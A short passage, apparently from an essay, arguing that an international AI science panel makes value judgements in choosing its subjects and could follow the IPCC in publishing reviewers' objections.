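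The critics are right, though, that a panel makes value judgements when it chooses which incident to study first and how to define its subject. Forty scientists can agree on every sentence of a report that leaves out the question someone else considers most important. The IPCC reduces this problem by letting governments agree on the outline before the authors start writing and by publishing the reviewers' objections afterwards. The AI panel could publish objections too without giving governments any control over its findings.
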